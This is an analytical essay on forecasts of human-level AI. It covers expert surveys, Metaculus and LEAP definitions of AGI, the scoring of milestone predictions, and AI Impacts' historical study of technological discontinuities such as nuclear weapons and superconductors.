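Critics often point out that only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts replies that this is normal for a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, with about 10 percent expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. Another recent survey of AI researchers, of similar size, had a response rate of 4 percent. The 2023 rate is ordinary by these comparisons, but the researchers who didn't respond could still have different opinions from those who did.

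AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offering respondents $50. In 2023, 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left after seeing the questions. The published defense mostly addresses a different worry, that researchers afraid of human extinction were more eager to take part, and deals less with dates.

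One of the checks showed that researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had responded at the average rate, the overall forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier, but the change would be small compared with the 17-year gap between answers to the two forms of the question.

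The objection that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting it is harder to answer. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This eases the concern about bias, since it means that few enthusiasts for the subject took the survey. But it also means that many of the answers were probably rough guesses made on the spot, which would explain why the form of the question influenced them so much.

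AI Impacts accepts much of this. Its FAQ lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions as the first of the survey's serious limitations, and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. AI Impacts defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than policymakers' unstated assumptions. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. That requires the errors to point in different directions and cancel out, so averaging won't remove a mistake that most of the field shares.

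The date also depends on which experts are surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Their median predictions for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is modest evidence in their favor, though a good forecast for one year does not show that someone can forecast fifteen years ahead.

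### A problem solved before its turn

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecasts of it. But AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and events have begun to test those forecasts. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The table lists the other six, from Grace and colleagues, and shows where HLMI falls among them.

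| Milestone | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Working out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Installing the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| HLMI (every task) | 24 |
| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

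The last task on the list took less than three years. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, as Todd notes, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so AI has also proved theorems fit for top journals about two decades early. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and is another of the seven Millennium problems.

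If the two figures are comparable, the estimated date became about four years later, going from 2050 (27 years from 2023) to about 2054 in the 2024 survey.

A 50 percent chance by 2050 is consistent with success in 2026, so one early result does not prove the researchers' probabilities wrong. But most people outside the survey also failed to predict it. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, yet gave a solution only a 7 percent chance by December 2027. This looks like a shared error, which averaging forecasts cannot remove.

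The order in which AI completed the tasks is a bigger problem for a single date than the size of the error. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous problem. That would put the novel at around 2030, but AI did the mathematics before then. Researchers may have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, which is a poor guide to how hard they are for a machine.

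HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives when the last task becomes feasible. If $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ are the dates of the separate tasks, then

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

HLMI therefore cannot be more likely by a given year than any one of the tasks it includes, and its 50 percent date cannot come before theirs. The 2023 answers break this rule, with HLMI at 24 years and the famous mathematical problem at 27. The difference is small enough to be sampling error, as only about 250 people estimated each task. Some respondents may also not have counted a problem no human had ever solved among the tasks of "human workers".

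Even without that contradiction, 24 years is surprisingly soon. If ten tasks each had an even chance of being feasible by 2047, and progress on each were independent of the others, the chance that all ten would be feasible by then would be one in 1,024. The real economy has thousands of tasks. Researchers put HLMI about as far away as the hardest single tasks on the list, so they must expect the tasks to become feasible more or less together, as they would if one general advance in AI made them all possible. The 2047 date therefore already reflects a view of AGI as a single arrival, although the researchers weren't asked about this.

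The mathematical results are some evidence against the idea that the tasks will arrive nearly together. Machines did the task that researchers placed last 24 years before its forecast date, but they still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. The remaining tasks could follow within a year or two, in which case they would all have arrived nearly together, only much sooner than anyone expected. The survey data cannot rule this out. But the data do show that AI researchers were unable to say which abilities would come first, and a date for the last ability is hard to trust when nobody knows which one it will be.

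The forecasts for HLMI have never followed the forecasts for the separate tasks very closely. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks on both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. Since 2016, the dates for 15 out of 18 tasks have moved later, yet the date for HLMI has moved 14 years earlier. These forecasts could be consistent, because only the slowest tasks determine when HLMI arrives. More likely, people answer the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast the field is moving, without working through the separate tasks.

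AI Impacts does not ask how long the transition will take, apart from some questions about an intelligence explosion after HLMI. With a small change, it could ask for the years in which machines will be able to do a tenth, half and nine-tenths of all occupations. Two researchers who expect machines to be able to do the last occupation in 2047 might disagree about the first tenth, with one expecting it in 2027 and the other in 2045, but the current survey would record them as having the same opinion.

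## How forecasting platforms and panels decide that AGI has arrived

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task, but nobody scores their answers. On forecasting platforms, someone must eventually rule on whether and when the event in each question happened, so the question needs criteria that person can apply.

A forecast that AGI will arrive can't be graded without criteria for what counts as AGI. Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, publishes a *State of AI Report* each autumn, in which he makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the ten from 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of his nine predictions from October 2026 is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in a Korean commentary, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that this is the only one of the nine that depends on a missing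 definition. If Benaich declares success next autumn, a critic with a stricter definition of AGI can declare failure without either of them being wrong.

### Four tests and one machine

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, turned a modest version of AGI into four tests:

1. A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. Judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.
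2. Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can settle. In "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too small", the reader has to work out that "it" is the box. The machine must get at least 90 percent right.
3. The mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The machine must do as well as a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
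4. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. The machine must learn to explore all 24 rooms from what it sees on the screen, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to pass all four tests. It should also be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out a bundle of specialized programs. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent, treats the question as settled "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 could write and DeepMind's Agent57 could play Atari games, but these were separate programs and neither could do both.

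Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder criteria for Metaculus seven months later. The machine must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve a set of programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions.

The table shows the median dates for both questions at various times.

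| When Metaculus showed the median | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November or December 2026 | no reading | April 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the latest readings.

### Why the date moved away as the machines improved

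Between early 2025 and June 2026, AI got much better at almost everything, yet the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about two years later. Part of the reason is that the earliest dates in the forecast passed without such a system arriving. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by some point in 2025, 50 percent by some point in 2026 and 75 percent by 2029. Suppose this meant a 40 percent chance by June 2026. When June 2026 came without an announcement, those 40 points had to move to later dates. The new median would then be the date by which the old forecast gave a 70 percent chance (the 40 points plus half of the remaining 60), which was around the end of 2028, even if nobody had changed their mind about how fast AI was improving. The median on Metaculus that month was 23 June 2028, so the passage of time alone could account for the whole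 delay.

On Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the median moved three and a half years later between February and October 2025. In February, forecasters had given general AI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by October 2026, so they had little probability to move to later dates when it had not arrived by October 2025. They had probably become more pessimistic about how soon it would arrive. In 2026 they changed their minds again. The latest median is 15 April 2030, only eleven days later than in February 2025, so comparing those two medians alone would miss both changes.

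Accounts differ on why nobody had announced a weakly general AI by mid-2026, when the best models were far better at mathematics than the average student. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, and a commentator named Schubert discussed how models had met every criterion except the Atari game. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) instead argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria, because only it has human opponents trying to make the machine fail.

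Some of the delay may have little to do with ability. Someone has to run the tests, and AI companies have few reasons to spend money on a forty-year-old game. They also train their chatbots not to pass for people. One trader on Manifold sold his shares in a market that depends on a Turing test because he expected this training to delay the result by years. Questions that rely on an outside contest may also end without a clear answer. In March 2025, Metaculus closed its 2021 question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "ambiguous". And a model that has read most of the public internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a perfect score might not count under a strict reading of the rules.

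Anthony could hardly have foreseen this in January 2020. Researchers still trained separate systems for language and games then, so the tests were sensible signs of generality. They have become worse signs since, because models can now do a great deal of valuable work without anyone checking whether they can explore all 24 rooms.

Like HLMI, a checklist is complete only on the date its last item is achieved. Allowing a few failures is one way to keep a single obscure task from delaying that date. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, chose ten very different tasks. AGI Society reports that they would take success at any eight as strong evidence of generality.

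Some forecasters call the harder checklist too strict, because a machine that could do all office work but could not guide a robot would fail. Others think it is too lenient. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76 percent that the first system to pass would not deserve the name AGI. The market's creator worries that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself could pass.

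Forecasters' answers to related questions are also hard to reconcile. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median for the time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to almost 10 years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI at the time. Medians of separate questions do not strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it is odd to expect superintelligence before a machine that can assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires, unless that task tests something other than intelligence.

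Sarma and colleagues suspect that checklists make the forecast dates too early because they narrow the idea of AGI. This is probably right overall, since the Metaculus dates are well before those of the expert surveys. But a checklist can also make the date too late if it requires an item that is no longer connected with the idea, as the one for weakly general AI shows.

Sarma and colleagues think better of Metaculus's forecasters than of its AGI questions. The forecasters' probabilities have matched events well on clear, short-term questions, but the AGI questions are neither clear nor short-term. In prediction markets with few traders, a rich person with a stake in AI could also move the price to influence public opinion.

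### A majority vote

The creator of the Manifold market on weak AGI tried to avoid using the checklist by letting "industry experts" decide whether weak AGI had arrived. One trader refused to bet on those terms because he thought such experts were biased. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a more careful attempt to use expert judgment. It regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters.

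Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of questions, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that a commercially available system meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025.
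2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Fixing the standard at 2025 keeps it from rising as workers get better at their jobs by using AI. The cost limit is generous. If an accountant's work costs $60 an hour, the machine may cost up to $300. But the word "every" means that a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years, and a system that a company keeps to itself does not count. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Under this definition, that model could not be AGI before OpenAI sold it.

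The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

These years are easy to misread because they leave out the other 20 percent. Take an imaginary panelist who gave exactly the experts' median answers. Her overall chance of agreement by year $y$ is

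$$P(\text{by } y) = 0.8 \times P(\text{by } y \mid \text{before } 2100)$$

This gives probabilities of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Her unconditional probability reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional figure is 62.5 percent. Her median year in the usual sense is therefore about seven years later than the one people quote.

Even 2050 is surprisingly late. In 2023, researchers gave a date of 2047 for HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people, and its panel answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. LEAP's higher standard of skill may explain part of the late date. Another likely reason is that the panelists were forecasting when there would be agreement that AGI had arrived, rather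 than when it would arrive.

### What it means to forecast an agreement

A LEAP panelist has to predict both what machines will be able to do and what her colleagues will conclude from it. If she expects a qualifying system in 2035 but thinks most of the panel will need five years to be convinced, she should answer 2040. The panel's agreement is closest to public recognition among the five senses of "event", though it involves a few hundred specialists instead of the whole public.

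The advantage of a panel is that nobody needs to write the tests decades ahead. Panelists in 2040 can use whatever evidence exists by then, without being bound to a fixed test such as an Atari game. But the panel's membership may change, and a panel of skeptics would recognize the same machine later than a panel of enthusiasts. The definition may also drift. A footnote in the institute's summary gives the standard as better than "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is considerably harder than beating the 90th percentile. Panelists who remember the footnote might therefore vote no while those who remember the two conditions vote yes.

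A majority rule can also turn a gradual change of opinion into a single date. Suppose that in 2034, 30 percent of the panel thinks AGI exists, and that share rises by four points a year. The official arrival date would be 2040, when the share first passes 50 percent, even though opinion shifted no more that year than in the years before.

The panel's record so far suggests that these dates are too late. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at most about a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at least 81 percent. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved with a proof made using AI in November 2026. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and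 company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Underestimating progress over 18 months does not prove that someone is wrong about 2050, but the eighth wave closed before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the panelists may well give earlier dates next time.

### When a vote share is mistaken for a probability

Forecasts of votes are also easy to misreport, as the institute found in November 2025. In LEAP's first wave, it had described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can book a good family holiday. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts'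 average answer was 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. When the institute published the results, it misreported the expected share of votes as a probability, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one assumed considerable progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and respondents couldn't choose "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stall would have to pick a scenario they considered far too optimistic, and the options might bias everyone's answers toward faster progress.

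A week later, Bouchard added a more basic objection, that the share of a vote is not a probability. Two panelists could both answer 23 percent, the average share of the panel they expect to call progress rapid, yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might see a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid, and expect nobody to do so otherwise. The other might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

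The first panelist would answer zero instead of 23 if she gave the single most likely result rather than the average. So the institute could read the answers as probabilities only if panelists expected near-unanimous votes and reported the average.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended using the panel's later judgment as the outcome, because no instrument measures whether progress was "rapid" and this method lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. He agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching", but still thought the results could be expressed as probabilities. By 2 December the institute had changed the text to state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit to the blogger titotal, who persuaded the institute that it had made an error.

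The correction was right, because the institute had never asked for the probabilities it reported. The AGI question in the eighth wave does not have this flaw, because panelists gave the probability that more than half of their colleagues would agree. In the same exchange, Murphy said that some people believed the slow scenario, written for 2030, had already come true in 2025, a view another participant found "crazy". This disagreement is a more serious problem for any panel vote, because both sides were judging the same machines, and the result would depend heavily on who is on the panel.

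### Keeping the scale and giving up the date

In the earlier example, where machines gain one of ten abilities every two years starting in 2022, the date of AGI depends on the method used to decide it. A checklist that tests only the first four abilities would be complete in 2028. Suppose instead that a panel of ten people decides, and the first will call a machine AGI once it has one ability, the second once it has two, and so on. More than half would agree in 2032, when machines have six abilities. A graded score, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, would not give a date unless someone chose a pass mark.

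The graded score loses the least information and would show whether progress was steady or sudden. It is less convenient for betting markets and treaties, which require a yes-or-no answer, and someone still has to decide what to measure and how to weight it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses a graded scale, but its scale measures AI's effects on society. On the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the eighth wave, experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

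Levels 9 and 10 together have a 35 percent chance, meaning that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is roughly the definition of transformative AI. The same panel's answers on AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance of a majority vote by 2039 that it has arrived. The first figure is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and the second comes from medians, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If the gap is real, many experts think AI could transform society before most of them agree to call it AGI.

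That is the reverse of the order Sarma and colleagues use to sort forecasts. In their scheme, an ability first exists, then companies build it into widely used products, and finally it measurably affects work, security or politics. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after first adopting electricity. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The order can reverse for AGI because a strict definition covers every occupation, and a machine that is superb at a few of them could change society before it meets that definition.

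Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable events that would prompt them to reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either could happen years before a majority of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists.

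## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

A forecast of when AGI will arrive leaves open whether AI will get there along its existing trend or in a leap far ahead of it. The rarer such leaps have been in other technologies, the stronger the reason a forecaster needs to expect one in AI. From at least 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts collected cases from the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a web page it substantially revised in April 2020, gives the results.

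### Measuring a jump in years

To find technologies that might have advanced abruptly, the researchers posted questions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. This produced about ninety suggestions. By December 2019, they had not started or had not finished work on around fifty of these, and they had found no usable data for many suggestions.

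The researchers also had to decide what to measure for each technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. One could measure how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what it costs to produce a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or how many workers the machines injure. The researchers favored metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They excluded metrics that someone could rig to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Katja Grace's street from one grocery store.

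Next they extrapolated the earlier trend, treating it as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They chose the period that seemed to form a single trend and used the average rate of progress between its first and last points. After one sudden advance they kept using the old rate, and switched to a faster one only after two in a row.

Suppose the old record was $m_0$, the new one is $m_1$, and $\Delta t$ years passed between them. If the metric had been growing by $r$ units a year, the size of the jump in years is

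$$D = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{r} - \Delta t$$

If it had been doubling every $T$ years, the size is

$$D = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right) - \Delta t$$

Suppose the record speed for some type of machine doubles every ten years and was 100 ten years ago. The record should now be 200, but someone builds a machine that reaches 1,600, eight times the trend. Going from 100 to 1,600 takes four doublings, or 40 years at the old rate. Only ten years have passed, so the machine is 30 years ahead of the trend.

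Because of the subtraction, a metric that stays flat for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as having jumped.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, large if it is worth at least 100 years, and substantial if it is either. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Many of the large discontinuities are not robust, because when the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new record can land far from the fitted line without surprising anyone.

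### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. The researchers found 88 substantial discontinuities in total but judged only 20 to be robust, 14 of which were also large. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The table lists the ten events, with AI Impacts' estimates of how many years each was ahead of its trend.

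| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
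| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge in New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
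| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The data are rough, and the researchers had to make many judgments. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected further work to change many details but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three entries.

Nuclear weapons are the example people raise most often in arguments about AI. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of each. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, scores about 0.5. The best conventional explosive in 1942 scored 1.85. Explosives had improved less than fourfold in over 1,100 years, doubling about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500. That was about 2,400 times the previous record, or just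 over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old rate.

The exact number of years means little, because it depends on how the earlier trend is drawn. A straight line through the same points would put the bomb nearly four million years ahead, while an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder would put it more than three thousand years ahead. But there is a jump under any sensible way of drawing the trend.

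The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons seems to disappear when it is measured per dollar. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the Manhattan Project's development cost is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is loose because the price of TNT doesn't include the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sudden drop in cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar conclusion about the war years, and calculates that by 1950 nuclear weapons could kill people at about a tenth of the cost of firebombing.

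AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and that there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Armies care more about destruction per dollar than destruction per kilogram, so perhaps we should expect destruction per dollar to improve more smoothly.

Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Mercury, the first one known, has to be below 4.2 kelvins (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record then rose by an average of 0.41 K a year, reaching 35 K in 1986 with a new kind of ceramic. The leading theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K. A year later, a related ceramic worked at 93 K. That 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years at the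 old rate, so the record jumped about 140 years ahead of its trend.

AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after this jump in superconducting temperature at 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the earlier rate. But the record for materials that work without extreme pressure then stood at about 133 K for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Egyptian pyramid builders similarly raised the height record for structures from 13 meters to almost 147 in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A discontinuity in AI could also be followed by a long plateau instead of a fast takeoff.

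### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events set speed records for crossing the Atlantic, and the flight of 1919 shows why that metric is prone to jumps. Passenger liners had gradually got faster for about eighty years. Planes were improving more quickly, but they couldn't fly far enough to compete. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. By the time planes could cross, they had improved for another sixteen years, and the first one to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner.

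The same thing happened with missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start out at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. Any missile that got across would have broken the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone following the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted this.

Many other jumps were in qualities other than the technology's main purpose. The study's 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A determined person can simply decide to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds, and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and was used mainly to frighten Parisians.

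Only three of the trends measured something close to overall value, such as the price of books. The researchers found no discontinuities in these three, but the data were so poor that they could have missed one.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace had not checked this carefully, but if it holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow, though it sometimes doesn't.

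A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped ahead of its trend. The researchers found no robust discontinuity from the printing press, Eli Whitney's cotton gin or penicillin. Penicillin seems to have been little better at curing syphilis than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant to take.

Two of the 38 trends were in AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point in 2008 only four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

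### How rare is rare?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because it looked for trends that had them, which inflates the share. The bound is loose because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in other years.

The chance for a particular year is much lower, since each trend had, on average, one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. But this figure is misleading for AGI, which is a level of ability and not a year. Grace also reports that about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend came from large, robust discontinuities. Suppose a metric climbs from 0 to 100 in a century and gains 14 of those points in a single year. A year picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being the year of the jump,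 while a level picked at random has a 14 percent chance of falling within it. So if we knew only that AI was a typical member of AI Impacts' collection, 14 percent would be the better estimate of the chance that it reaches human level in a large jump. That estimate is probably too high, since the collection favors technologies that jumped.

To get a less biased sample, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about discontinuities (*Added techprior database*, 2020). Sempere, who had earlier helped AI Impacts with its work on ship sizes, read briefly about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the sample. They include nuclear weapons, printing, radar and the cheap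 production of aluminum.

Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity. That makes 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10 percent over the life of a technology. For AI he raised the estimate to 30 percent, though he admitted he had no principled method for this.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same selection process. AI Impacts had mostly tested technologies that already looked like promising candidates, while Sempere had looked at technologies in general to see how many were promising. Of the eight technologies that appeared in both projects, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those as large and robust. If the same share of Sempere's 24 percent held up, the result would again be about 10 percent. Seven cases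 are too few to put much weight on this agreement.

The researcher also suspected that 10 percent was too high for any single technology, because some items on the list were broad. "Robotics," unlike "condoms," covers many technologies, any of which might have jumped. To check this, Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow items and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group. This is some evidence against the objection, but he made all the judgments himself and suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many.

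### How much depends on the metric

Some critics think the whole exercise is empty, because a researcher can get either answer by choosing what to measure and over what period. AI Impacts' own cases give them plenty of material:

- The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time. Some taller buildings of the past had since lost their spires or fallen down.
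- The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead for a message of 140 characters. It was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.
- The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The sizes of British warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a particular date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

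In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the study, concluded from it that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and that fast progress usually comes both before and after a major advance. One reader objected that such patterns come from choosing the metric and the period to suit the story. He wrote, "Zoom in far enough and any curve looks smooth", and said this would be true even of an AI that became superintelligent overnight. He thought someone trying to foresee the atomic bomb would have learned more from the masses of atoms, which show how much energy fission releases, than from the history of explosives.

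Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not a law. Nuclear weapons were an exception, he thought, because the uranium in one early bomb was worth about a billion dollars, which gave its designers every reason to get it right the first time. The laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier light sources, but experiments were cheap, and the first laser was not very useful. If he is right, the size of the physical advantage does not determine how suddenly a useful product appears.

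Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend depends on the metric, but some jumps appear under most reasonable choices of metric and trend, while others do not. Fat Man was thousands of years ahead of any plausible trend in explosive power per kilogram, whereas most of the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year lead comes from the shape of the curve fitted to past data. Researchers can make the answers less arbitrary by choosing a metric that matters before they look at the result.

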